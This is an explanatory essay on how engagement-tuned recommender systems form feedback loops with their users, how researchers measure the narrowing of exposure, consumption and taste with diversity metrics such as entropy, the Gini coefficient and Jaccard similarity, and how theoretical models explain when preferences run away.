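# Engagement optimisation and the narrowing of user behaviour, from recommender systems to chatbots

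## How an engagement-tuned recommender and its users form a loop

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each user, usually from predictions based on past behaviour. Amazon launched the first widely known recommender in the late 1990s for products, and Netflix launched one for films in 2000. Social media companies adopted recommenders only in the 2010s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, but some have since built a whole product around them. TikTok's users, for example, spend most of their time in the For You feed, a stream of short videos that the recommender chooses.

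Most large platforms tune their recommenders for engagement, measured by signals such as clicks, watch time or return visits. A recommender uses people's past behaviour to predict what they will engage with. Its recommendations then partly shape what they do next, and that behaviour trains later recommendations, forming a feedback loop. If the loop favours whatever a user has already watched, the variety of what she sees, watches or even likes could fall over time. Such a fall is called narrowing, but the term is vague unless one specifies what has narrowed.

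The activist Eli Pariser gave the worry its best-known name in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, which predicted that personalised search results and news feeds would isolate people intellectually and fragment society. The companies accept that there is a risk. TikTok (2023), for example, wrote that optimising for relevance might produce "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos". Whether it does has to be tested, because platforms also take steps to vary the feed, and people's interests change for reasons unrelated to the feed.

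### One turn of the loop

Ana, an imaginary user, opens a short-video app. In the past month she has watched a lot of baking videos, some football and little else. She also sings in a choir, but the app has no data about that.

At Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video platform, the recommender handles more than 400,000 requests a second and must answer each within half a second, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). No platform can run its best prediction model on every video under those conditions, so a step that needs less computation first narrows the choice. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this step on one of the largest short-video platforms, where several retrieval systems select a few hundred candidates from billions of videos. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) had earlier described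 the same division between gathering candidates and ranking them.

Retrieval relies on similarities between users. TikTok's introduction to its system explains that if someone else has engaged with two of the videos that Ana engaged with, a third video from that person's history becomes a likely candidate for her. Retrieval is fast because it matches users and videos only roughly, and the videos it drops never reach the more accurate ranking model. In the shopping service that *OneMall* (2026) describes, the retrieval model uses separate descriptions of the user and the item. Only the ranking model also uses features that combine the two, such as the user's past clicks on items with the same tag, which make its predictions much more accurate.

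The ranking model then gives each surviving candidate a score. TikTok lists the actions it predicts, among them the chance that the user will like, share, finish or skip the video, mark it "Not Interested", or watch for a certain time. It combines the predictions into one number. A simple version of the arithmetic, which Facebook adopted in 2018 for its "meaningful social interactions" score, is a weighted sum:

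score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take this action on this item, and staff at the company set the weights by hand. Facebook also adjusted the result for how close the user was to the person posting. Video platforms rely more on watch time. *Personalized Tree-Based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short Video Recommendation* (2025) reports that predicted watch time raises a video's ranking score on Kuaishou's main page. Watch time was also the main measure of success when the engineers tested a new predictor there for a week.

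To keep Ana's case simple, suppose her app scores videos by expected watch time alone. It predicts 24 seconds for a sourdough video, 20 for cake decorating, 15 for a football clip and 6 for a choir rehearsal. It has three places to fill, so it shows her the first three.

A platform usually adjusts its selection of videos before showing them. TikTok compares consecutive videos and replaces some if they are too alike, for example because they use the same sound, and it applies other rules on factors such as region and the creator's age. Comparing neighbouring videos breaks up repetition within a sitting, but it does not limit how far the mix of topics can drift over several months.

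Ana watches the sourdough video to the end and half of the cake video. She swipes the football away after two seconds because the tram has reached her stop. The app logs all three actions. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system built at ByteDance, the company that launched TikTok, turns such records into training examples. A program joins a stream of the user's actions with a stream of the features that the model used when it made its prediction. *MISS* (2025) reports that Kuaishou produces tens of billions of training logs a day from 400 million daily users.

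The last step is retraining, and it can follow almost at once. Monolith keeps training its model after it has gone live. About once a minute it sends out new values for recently active users and items, while the parts of the model that change more slowly are updated daily. In a live test on an advertising model, Liu and colleagues found that training continuously instead of in batches improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 14 to 18 per cent on each of seven days. When Ana next opens the app, perhaps on the tram home, her score for sourdough is higher and her score for football is slightly lower, even though she stopped watching the football only because she had reached her tram stop.

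Newer recommenders are built differently, but the loop stays largely the same. OneRec, the system in the Kuaishou report, replaces the separate stages with a single model that generates recommendations directly. It handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main apps and raised time spent in them by 0.54 and 1.24 per cent. Its inputs still come from the user's own past: the latest 20 interactions, 256 interactions that showed high engagement, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos.

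### Why platforms learn from behaviour

Ana never told the app what she likes. Her watching and swiping are implicit feedback, behaviour that a platform takes as a sign of liking, rather than a rating or an answer to a question. Netflix originally used ratings to predict how many stars a customer would give a film, and for a public competition in 2006 it released 100 million ratings by half a million users, or about 200 each. By comparison, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that somebody who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half of the videos leaves more than half a million records.

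The amount of engagement data is only part of its appeal. Companies can also measure engagement with every item within seconds. They may want customers who are satisfied and still using the product next year, but nobody can measure how much one video contributes to that. Engagement is also a reasonable proxy for revenue, because people who use an app more tend to come back and see more advertisements.

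Engagement is an imperfect measure of what users like, and its accuracy depends largely on which behaviour a platform counts. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, which encouraged misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time, so a click followed by a quick exit counts for little. TikTok gives extra weight to finishing a longer video, though viewers can finish a video they did not much enjoy. People also pay more attention to items near the top of a feed, so some of their response to an item is due to its position. For political posts, there is direct evidence that engagement differs from preference. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

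Platforms also collect explicit signals, such as likes, follows and taps on the "Not Interested" button, but Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) describes TikTok as relying heavily on implicit ones like viewing time. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of the same feed, notes user complaints that the button doesn't stop similar content from appearing. If those users are right, the loop gives much more weight to people's behaviour than to their stated preferences.

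### What the log leaves out

The app never showed Ana the choir rehearsal video, so the log contains no reaction to it. She might have watched it all twice, but the app's estimate stays at 6 seconds, so other videos will outrank it again tomorrow.

Logging bias means that the system gets feedback only on what it chose to show, and it chose using its earlier estimates. The errors that remain are therefore mostly underestimates. If the model overestimates a user's interest in a video, it shows the video, the user swipes it away and the estimate falls. If it underestimates that interest, it doesn't show the video and gets no feedback that could correct the estimate. Each user also sees only a small fraction of the available videos. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) released six months of data from the Russian platform VK, with over 40 billion interactions between 10 million users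 and almost 20 million videos. That is roughly 4,000 interactions per user, so the average user left a record on at most about one video in 5,000.

A recommender fills the gap by extrapolating from similar users and similar items, and this often works. If Ana finishes a clip that choir singers tend to finish, the recommender raises its estimate of her interest in the rehearsal, even though she has never watched one. But extrapolation also needs data, and little-watched items have the least. Monolith even leaves users and items that have occurred only a few times out of its tables, on the grounds that they contribute little to accuracy. Choices like this add to popularity bias, the tendency of a recommender to favour popular items because it has more data on them.

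The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing items with uncertain appeal to learn whether the user likes them. TikTok says that it sometimes inserts videos unrelated to a user's expressed interests, partly for this purpose. Researchers can go further and choose items at random. *KuaiRand* (2022) is a dataset built around videos shown to users at random, so the recommender's earlier predictions did not determine which reactions were logged. Exploration often lowers engagement in the short run because it includes less certain items, so an ordinary test over a few weeks will tend to favour less exploration.

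An experiment by Su and colleagues shows how much a log can miss. They randomly divided both users and videos into two groups, and users could see only the videos in their own group. In one group the normal system filled every slot. In the other the platform reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos, and stopped promoting a video this way once it had collected a set number of positive interactions. Over the next three months the second group had about 50 per cent more videos that gained 10,000 further positive interactions, and the advantage was about the same at a threshold of 10 million. So the normal system had been passing over videos that large audiences would enjoy. Some of the difference came from creators, who produced more successful videos when the platform reserved slots for new work. The experiment measured the success of videos, so it does not show whether any individual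 viewer watched a wider range.

Su and colleagues nevertheless open their paper by stating, as a known effect, that the loop confines users "to a narrower set of content". Logging bias makes that plausible but not certain, because a low estimate for a video may be correct, in which case the user loses nothing when the recommender leaves it out.

### Exposure, consumption and taste

A user's exposure, consumption and taste could each narrow without the others narrowing. Exposure is what the system shows her. Consumption is what she actually watches, plays, reads or buys. Taste is what she would choose if every kind of item were equally easy to find.

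Imagine Ana's kitchen tap starts to leak. She watches twenty repair videos in a weekend, most of them to the end, and fixes the tap. For the next two weeks, half of her feed is plumbing. Her exposure has narrowed. Her consumption may or may not have narrowed. She might skip the plumbing videos and watch the same mix of baking and football as before, or she might be tired in the evenings and watch whatever comes up. Her taste has not changed. Given a page with plumbing, baking, football and choral music side by side, she would make the same choice as before the leak.

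Other combinations are just as ordinary. A friend might teach Ana chess, and she might then watch little else, so that her feed fills with chess. Her exposure, consumption and taste have all narrowed, but the recommender didn't start it. Or a year of baking videos might turn a mild interest into her only one, so that she would skip football even on a page that gave both equal space. This last case would support the strongest version of the worry. It also calls for a different remedy, because a more varied feed restores variety at once when only exposure has narrowed, but a user whose taste has changed may scroll past the other videos.

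Exposure, consumption and taste are also not equally easy to study. A platform's servers hold a complete record of exposure and a good record of consumption, as long as the user stays on that platform. They hold no record of taste, so researchers have to infer it from what people choose when the offer changes. If a log shows Ana watching more and more baking videos, it is equally consistent with a feed that offered her little else and with her discovering that she loves baking. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on algorithms treats such patterns as joint products of design and behaviour, and judges that researchers are still far from being able to observe and explain the loops behind them, partly because they lack access to the platforms.

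### One narrow user and many similar ones

All of this concerns variety within one person's feed, viewing or preferences. Homogenisation is growing similarity between different people, and it can decrease while individual narrowing increases, or the reverse. If Ana's viewing shrinks to baking while her neighbour Ben's shrinks to football, the two have less in common. If the app instead gives both of them the same fifty hits from every genre, each may watch a wider range than last year while their viewing becomes more alike.

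A single recommender can make users' feeds both more alike and more different. TikTok starts new users who pick no categories on a general feed of popular videos, which makes their feeds similar, and then adjusts each feed to the individual, which makes them differ. Matching people to others with a shared history makes feeds more similar again, but within groups. A finding about one of these quantities therefore cannot stand in for the other, and each needs its own measure.

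A chatbot can also form this loop, writing a new reply at each turn instead of choosing among existing clips as Ana's video app did. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this with its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company deploys a model, logs how people respond, uses those logs to help train the next version, and tests whether that version raises engagement.

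## How narrowing is measured

Researchers disagree on how to define a filter bubble, and therefore on how to measure one. Tech Policy Press' *From filter bubbles echo chambers and rabbit holes to feedback loops* lists several attempts that have little in common. For example, Leysen and colleagues (2022) defined a filter bubble in terms of exposure, as a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. Chitra and Musco (2019) computed how far people's expressed opinions differ from those of their neighbours in a social network.

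Most studies of recommenders use a formula to compute how varied a list of items is, either by sorting the items into categories or by comparing them with one another. The same formula can measure exposure or consumption, depending on whether the list holds what the system showed a user or what the user went on to play, but none of these formulas measures taste.

### Variety within one person's list

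Ana, the imaginary user from the baking video example, also uses a music app. In the first week she plays ten songs, two from each of five genres. In the second week she plays six songs from one genre and one from each of the other four. In the third week she plays ten songs from a single genre.

The simplest measure is the number of distinct genres, which is five, five and one for the three weeks. Some studies divide this by the number of genres in the catalogue and call the result coverage. Each measure gives the first two weeks the same value, although one genre dominated the second week.

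Shannon entropy also takes account of how the plays divide between genres. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of Ana's plays that went to each genre, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is high when it is hard to guess the genre of a play picked at random. In the even week, each of the five genres has a share of 0.2, so H = log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In the second week, the large genre contributes 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6), about 0.44, and each of the four small ones contributes 0.1 × log₂ 10, about 0.33, for a total of about 1.77 bits. In the third week, every play is in the same genre, so the entropy is 0.

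Entropy in bits is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into the effective number of categories, 2 to the power H. This is the number of equally popular genres that would produce the same entropy. It is 5 for the first week, about 3.4 for the second and 1 for the third. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective number of topics to compare newspaper readers who got AI-written answers in their search results with readers who did not.

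The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income. *DGCN* (2021) explains the adaptation by treating the number of items in a category as that category's wealth. The formula is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2 d² w̄)

where wᵢ is the number of plays of genre i, d is the number of genres and w̄ is the average number of plays per genre. A higher Gini means less variety, the reverse of entropy. In Ana's second week, the large genre differs by 5 plays from each of the four others. The sum counts each of those pairs twice, which makes 40. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 2 = 100, so G is 0.4.

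The result depends heavily on which genres the sum includes. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) computes each user's Gini only over the items that user has consumed. Ana's third week then has one genre and no differences to add up, so its Gini is 0, the same as the perfectly even week. This version measures evenness but not breadth. If the app offers 20 genres and the sum includes the ones she never played, the third week has the highest Gini of the three.

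| Plays per genre | Distinct genres | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Gini, played genres only | Gini, all 20 genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5 | 2.32 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.77 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

The narrower version of the Gini can therefore fall even if a user has tried nothing new. Barlacchi and colleagues interpret one such fall in their simulations of music listening as users redistributing their plays among music they already played.

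Counts, entropy and the Gini coefficient also treat every pair of categories as equally different. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compares someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often with someone who divides her time between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. A measure that counts songs gives both listeners the same diversity score.

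To take similarity into account, researchers use an embedding, which gives each item a position in a mathematical space so that related items lie close together. Spotify built its embedding from more than 850 million playlists, and it places songs near each other if they tend to appear in the same playlists. Researchers can then compute the average distance between all pairs of items in a list:

average distance = (2 / n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over each pair of the n items once

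The distance d is often one minus the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two items' positions. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes this average distance, usually called intra-list diversity, as the most widely used measure of its type. Anderson and colleagues use a related measure, the generalist-specialist score. They find the centre of all the songs a user has played, weighted by plays, and average the cosine similarity between each play and that centre. A high score means the songs lie close together, so the user is a specialist. Across Spotify users, the score had a correlation of −0.77 with entropy over genres, so the two measures usually, but not always, agree about who listens widely.

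Average distance can fall even when a user's choices broaden. Suppose Ana plays two songs at distance 1 from each other, then a third at distance 0.5 from both. She has played more kinds of music, but her average distance has fallen from 1 to 0.67. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (2026) describes work by Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), who set out properties that a good diversity measure should have. For example, combining two sets should give a more diverse set than either alone, and replacing an item with a copy of one already in the set should reduce diversity. They found that known measures did not have all of these properties.

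Embeddings also reflect only the data they are trained on, so two songs that sound alike will be far apart in Spotify's space if different people put them on different playlists.

### Variety across many people

The same formulas can measure aggregate diversity if researchers first combine all users' consumption. Aggregate diversity can rise while individual diversity falls, or vice versa.

Suppose Ana plays only songs a and b, and Ben plays only c and d. Each plays a song six times a week, split evenly between their two songs. A new recommender then leads both of them to split their six plays evenly between a, b and c. Each person's variety has risen from two songs to three, but aggregate diversity, the number of different songs they play between them, has fallen from four to three. The Gini coefficient of plays across the four songs has risen from 0 to 0.25.

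Ana and Ben have also become more alike. A common measure of this is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two users share by the number that at least one of them has consumed:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The two users' overlap was 0 before the new recommender, because they shared none of the four songs, and 1 afterwards. Researchers usually average this overlap over all pairs of users to measure homogenisation.

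Users can become more similar without aggregate diversity falling. If the recommender had led both neighbours to play all four songs, their Jaccard similarity would still have risen from 0 to 1, but they would have played four songs between them, as before.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) uses variances to separate differences between users from variety within each user's consumption. Its model gives each item a position on a numerical scale of genre and averages the positions of the items each user consumes. The variance of these averages across users measures how much users differ, and the variance within each user's consumption measures how widely that user ranges. The paper defines the filter bubble effect as the first variance divided by the average of the second across users. This ratio falls when users converge on the same hits, but also when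 each user explores more, so the ratio alone does not show which happened.

In real data, individual and aggregate diversity often rise and fall together. *Measuring Online Filter Bubbles* (Nikolov, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) found a strong correlation between them in Twitter posts and search logs. Aggregate diversity can therefore help estimate individual diversity when only collective data are available, but a change in the recommender could end the correlation, as it did for Ana and Ben.

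Simple counts also become less informative as the number of users grows. If a hundred million people use a catalogue of ten thousand films, almost every film will have at least one viewer, so the number of distinct films watched can hardly change. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) makes this point about counting the distinct items recommended across all users, and also uses entropy and the Gini coefficient. Jaccard similarity is limited when users have played different numbers of songs. A user with 10 songs and a user with 100 cannot score above 0.1, even if the second has played everything the first has.

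### Choices that can decide a result

Two teams can apply the same formula to the same users and reach different conclusions, because they have to choose what to count first.

One choice in measuring narrowing is how detailed the content categories should be. If Ana used to watch every kind of baking video and now watches only sourdough, her consumption has narrowed, but a study that counts "baking" as one category will find no change. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024) found a stronger filter bubble when they used more detailed categories. Counting individual items is too detailed for short videos, because people seldom watch the same one twice and the count mostly reflects how many videos they watched. It makes more sense for songs, which people do replay.

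The level of analysis can even determine whether a study finds an effect. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* discusses a dispute about whether Facebook's feed ranking separates conservative from liberal audiences. Ranking appeared to increase the separation when researchers grouped stories by the website that published them, but when they examined individual links, the separation was the same before and after ranking. Grouping by website treats every story from a newspaper as politically identical, which is a good reason to trust the analysis of links more.

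Lee and colleagues analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website. One group got ordinary search results, and the other also got an AI-written answer that cited up to five articles. On average, readers who got the AI-written answer consumed 5.55 effective topics, compared with 4.58 for those who got only search results.

A computer model had sorted the articles into 58 topics. When Lee and colleagues ran it again with a different random starting point, it produced 72 topics and the difference shrank to 0.32. They then compared the two models using only content that both could classify, and standardised how cited articles counted towards an answer, which gave differences of 0.36 and 0.47. The direction of the finding is fairly secure, but its size depends on details of the method.

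The result also depends on what counts as consumption. Lee and colleagues counted a displayed answer as equal to an opened article, and gave the answer the average topics of the articles it cited. An answer based on five articles can easily cover more topics than a single article. When they counted only opened articles, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how concentrated each reader's consumption was. Nobody knows how much of each answer people read, so the measured increase in variety is partly an increase in what they were shown.

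The results also depend on the period over which researchers collect the data. Suppose a man plays the same favourite song six times every month, along with four songs that are new to him, once each. In any single month, his effective number of songs is 3.4 and his Gini, over the songs he played, is 0.4. If researchers instead count everything he played from January to December, his effective number is 9.2 and his Gini is 0.58. His listening seems to have broadened by the effective number and narrowed by the Gini, although his habits stayed the same all year.

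In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, the average individual Gini rises over time. They compute it from each user's consumption history but do not state a time window. If the history is cumulative, some of the rise may occur because repeated favourites accumulate.

Separate windows avoid this problem, but short ones are noisy. Anderson and colleagues used the first 28 days of each month, so every weekday appeared equally often. Users' scores in July 2018 correlated at 0.72 with their scores in August, which the researchers took as a sign that even a month of listening contains a good deal of noise.

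Finally, people who consume more tend to consume a wider range, even if their preferences are the same. Someone who picks at random from 20 genres will play four or five of them in five plays, and nearly all of them in 100 plays. If a recommender gets people to watch more, the number of genres they watch may rise for that reason alone.

One correction is to compare equal amounts of consumption. Lee and colleagues drew two articles or answers at random for each reader and found almost the same difference, 0.96 effective topics. But only readers with at least two articles or answers could be included, and the AI answers themselves helped people reach that number. About 61 per cent of the readers who got answers qualified for the main analysis, compared with 30 per cent of the others, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of reader, which this method doesn't correct for.

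The same problem affects the measure of similarity between readers. Lee and colleagues gave any pair in which one reader had no measured consumption a similarity of zero. Average similarity rose from 0.026 to 0.068 with AI answers, but the share of readers with some measured consumption also rose, from about 60 to 89 per cent. Without the pairs that scored zero for this reason, the published figures imply a rise from roughly 0.070 to 0.086. Readers did overlap more, but most of the apparent increase came from having more readers to compare.

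Anderson and colleagues correct for activity by ranking the diversity of each user's listening against that of other users who played a similar number of songs in the same period. This works well for identifying users whose listening became more or less diverse than their peers', but it cannot detect a change that affects everybody equally. If all users narrowed by the same amount, their ranks would not change.

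### Narrower than what?

Every claim about narrowing needs a comparison, and the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Suppose Ana's feed has an effective number of 6 genres, down from 8 a year ago. Her feed has narrowed over the year, and it is narrower than a list of the most popular videos (7) or a random selection (15), but it is broader than what she watches when she searches for videos herself (5).

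A user's own past behaviour is the natural comparison if the worry is that a feedback loop narrows behaviour gradually. *How should we measure filter bubbles?* frames the concern about news recommenders as whether they expose users to less diverse content over time. But a change over a year may have other causes, such as a new job or a new category in the app. Noise can also mislead. If users' diversity scores have a correlation of 0.72 from one month to the next, those who score well above the average in one month will on average score closer to it in the next. A researcher who follows only the users with the most diverse behaviour will therefore see them appear to narrow, even if the recommender has no effect.

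Comparing people's behaviour with and without a recommender comes closest to answering what most people want to know, but such comparisons are hard to find. Anderson and colleagues compared the music each Spotify user chose with the music that playlists and radio stations played for the same user. This controls for differences between people but not between occasions, since somebody may search when she wants something new and start a radio station when she wants more of the same. Nikolov and colleagues found that people reached a narrower range of websites through social media than through search, but search engines also rank what they show, so the study compared two kinds of filter.

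Platforms can more easily compare personalised recommendations with a list of popular items. Everyone gets the same list, so its aggregate diversity is low and personalisation tends to look good by comparison. The result is less predictable for the diversity of what one person sees, because a popular list usually mixes genres that few people would combine. A random feed, like the random videos in the KuaiRand dataset, shows what the catalogue contains. Almost any useful recommender will be narrower than that, so this comparison does not show whether the user has lost anything she would have wanted.

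Older media are another point of comparison. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's music streaming with the programmes of popular French radio stations. The stations tended to repeat songs more than the listeners did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists. Whether streaming is more varied than radio therefore depends on whether variety is judged by repetition or by the artists' popularity.

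Feng and colleagues propose measuring narrowing by varying the user's behaviour instead of the recommender. They use language models to simulate two groups of users with the same tastes. One group tries to explore beyond those tastes, while the other relies on the recommendations. They divide the number of categories the system shows the first group by the number it shows the second. A ratio near 1 means that trying to explore makes little difference, which they consider a severe filter bubble. This ratio is closer to what people mean by being trapped than a plain diversity score is. But the ratio is the same whether a system shows the two groups 4 and 2 categories or 20 and 10, and the simulated users may not explore as real people would.

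### Why lower consumption diversity does not prove a change in taste

Suppose Ana's listening falls from an effective number of 5 genres to 3.4, measured over a sensible time window and corrected for how much she plays. Her consumption in that app has narrowed, but, as with her baking videos, researchers can't tell from the log whether the app offered her less variety or her taste changed. She may also have moved her jazz listening to another service, or taken up running and wanted only fast music.

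Feng and colleagues similarly argue that a decline in the diversity of recommendations can reflect the user's own preferences and behaviour as well as the system. In one of their simulations, telling users to explore slowed the decline more than switching to a different recommendation model did.

Some studies use language that makes it easy to confuse what users consume with what they prefer. Anderson and colleagues call the average position of the songs a user has played her "taste profile", although it summarises consumption. If a platform changed the songs it played to her, her profile would move even if her preferences stayed the same.

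Better formulas cannot solve this problem, and giving Ana an open and equal choice of genres after the fall would solve only part of it. If she returned to 5 effective genres, the fall was probably due to what the app offered or to her circumstances. If she stayed at 3.4, her taste might have changed, or she might have preferred those genres all along and played the others only because the app kept suggesting them. To tell which, researchers would need to have given her the same choice before the fall as well.

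## Models of why the loop narrows, and when it does not

Researchers can use a model to identify what would have to be true for a feed to change someone's taste, although they cannot tell from a log whether this has happened. They choose a rule for how users respond to recommendations and work out how the loop would develop. Their conclusions differ widely, mostly because they start from different assumptions about taste.

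### Selection with fixed taste

Suppose Ana's video app has only two genres. She likes a video from genre A with probability 0.6 and one from genre B with probability 0.5, and nothing the app does changes those numbers. A greedy recommender, which always picks the option it predicts she is most likely to like, shows her A in every round. Her exposure narrows to one genre although she likes the two almost equally, and the same would happen if the probabilities were 0.501 and 0.500. If she watches only what the app shows, her consumption also narrows, even though her taste hasn't changed.

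The collapse happens because the app always shows the item with the highest score. Many models use a gentler rule called softmax, which shows each item with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), so a higher β favours high-scoring items more strongly. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that Ana likes a genre, the app shows A in 60 per cent of rounds at β = 1, 69 per cent at β = 2 and 98 per cent at β = 10. A platform has a reason to prefer a high β, because showing only A gets 0.6 likes per round, while an even mix gets 0.55.

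Greedy selection does more harm when the app has to estimate the probabilities. Suppose Ben likes each video in genre A with probability 0.6 and each video in genre B with probability 0.7, and the app tries each genre twice before selecting greedily. There is a 9 per cent chance that he likes neither B video and an 84 per cent chance that he likes at least one A video. Both happen for about 7.6 per cent of users like him. The app's average for B is then zero, while its average for A stays above zero because he has liked at least one A video. The app therefore never shows him B again, so it cannot correct its estimate.

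This is the basic theoretical case for exploration. If the app showed the lower-rated genre once every 20 rounds, it would eventually learn that Ben prefers B. Under the same policy, Ana, who does prefer A, would give only 0.005 fewer likes per round on average.

Users may need exploration as well, because they do not always know what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who infers her preferences from how much she enjoys what a provider offers. She learns them only if the offers vary enough. If every song Ana hears is both slow and acoustic, she cannot learn from ten more such songs which of the two features she enjoys. When the songs on offer change, her choices might shift because she is discovering what she likes, even though it looks as if her taste has changed.

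### Taste that moves with exposure

Now suppose that Ana's taste changes with what the app shows her. In each round, her liking for the genre shown moves 5 per cent of the way to 1, and her liking for the other genre falls by 5 per cent. The table gives the results for an app that shows only A and for one that shows only B because of an early error.

| Rounds | Only A: liking for A | Only A: liking for B | Only B: liking for A | Only B: liking for B |
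|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.475 | 0.57 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.639 | 0.451 | 0.542 | 0.549 |
| 20 | 0.857 | 0.179 | 0.215 | 0.821 |
| 50 | 0.969 | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.962 |

If the app shows only A, a gap of 0.1 grows to almost 0.7 in 20 rounds, and a page with both genres would no longer restore the old mix. If it shows only B, Ana prefers B after two rounds, so the app's wrong prediction has become correct. Accurate predictions therefore do not prove that a recommender has identified the taste a person would have had without it.

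Under this rule, Ana's liking for a genre tends on average towards the share of rounds in which the app shows it. If the app showed her B in one round in ten and A in the rest, her liking would end up near 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With an even split, both would end up near 0.5. Her tastes would therefore depend on how much the app explored, but this result relies on the invented rule that liking fades without exposure. If her liking for B stayed at 0.5 while the app ignored it, she would grow keener on A without losing interest in B.

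Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out more general conditions for runaway. They represent a user's interest in an item or category of items as a number that can be positive or negative. Interest is degenerate if its distance from the starting point grows without limit. Weakly degenerate interest keeps reaching new extremes but may return in between, while strongly degenerate interest moves away permanently.

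Suppose the system keeps showing an item for ever. Weak degeneracy then follows, roughly, if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. Even interest that wanders at random can meet this condition, so weak degeneracy does not imply that the feed reinforces anything. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, each change in interest is limited to a maximum size and interest far from the middle moves further out by at least a fixed amount on average. This last condition means that liking leads to more liking, and that the effect does not fade as interest grows.

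Interest does not always run away. In the simplest case that Jiang and colleagues analyse, it follows the equation

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k) μₜ + b

where μₜ is interest at time t, and k and b are constants. If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at its resting level. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, however often the system shows the item. Ana's liking for A follows this equation with k = −0.05 and b = 0.05, so it settles, but it settles at 1, the end of the scale. Jiang and colleagues extend their definition to bounded scales like hers, where approaching the end counts as degenerate.

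They also simulated a user who saw 5 of 100 items at a time. Clicking an item raised her interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it lowered her interest by the same amount. Four of the five recommenders they tested soon concentrated both the feed and the user's strongest interests on about five items. The four included two standard methods that balance exploration against showing known favourites. The fifth chose items at random, and interests still drifted to extremes, but much more slowly.

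Jiang and colleagues modelled exploration by adding random noise to the ranking of a recommender that had perfect information about the user's current interests. A little noise made interests run away faster, because the recommender happened to show items that were especially good at reinforcing themselves. More noise slowed the process down, but no amount of exploration could stop it as long as the set of items was fixed. Exploration combined with a steady supply of new items could stop it, because the system then did not have to keep showing any one item forever. Short-video apps have such a supply, but it helps much less if people become attached to genres rather than single videos, because the number of genres hardly grows.

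In Jiang and colleagues' theory, a click on one item gives no information about similar items. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this leaves out how real recommenders work. In their model, the system describes each user and each item by a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. If the score is positive, the system predicts that the user is more likely than not to like the item. The system updates the user's numbers after each response.

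The model's central assumption is that a user always likes an item a little more than the system predicts if its score is positive, and a little less if it is negative. The effect is small for items about which she already has a firm opinion. For a user of medium sensitivity and an item with a score of 0.4, the predicted probability of a like is 0.60, while the real probability is about 0.76. The system therefore receives more likes than it predicted and raises the score, but her real liking then exceeds the new prediction too.

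Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, this process has only one resting point, where every score is zero, and that this point is unstable. If the items' features are also uncorrelated, each positive score rises and each negative score falls at every step. The proof holds for any steepness of ranking, so a more exploratory softmax rule cannot produce a stable balance. Their simulations, on invented items and on real film and song ratings, suggest that such a rule and smaller updates to the user's numbers can each still slow the concentration of the feed. All of these results depend on the assumed drift, without which the expected update is zero and the scores stay where they are.

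The same team ran an experiment on Facebook with about 37,000 users in each group, all of whom had been seeing many videos with borderline nudity. For three weeks, the system cut the scores of such videos by 90 per cent for one group. That group saw fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. The result suggests that a platform can reduce one overrepresented type of video without lowering engagement. It does not test the drift assumption, because nobody measured what the users would have chosen from an open selection of videos.

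Rising engagement is also hard to interpret if exposure changes taste. In the simulations of *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), users come to like items simply because they have seen them before. Engagement rises with the strength of this effect, especially under a steep ranking. A platform whose engagement rises may have found better items, or it may have repeated the old ones until people liked them more.

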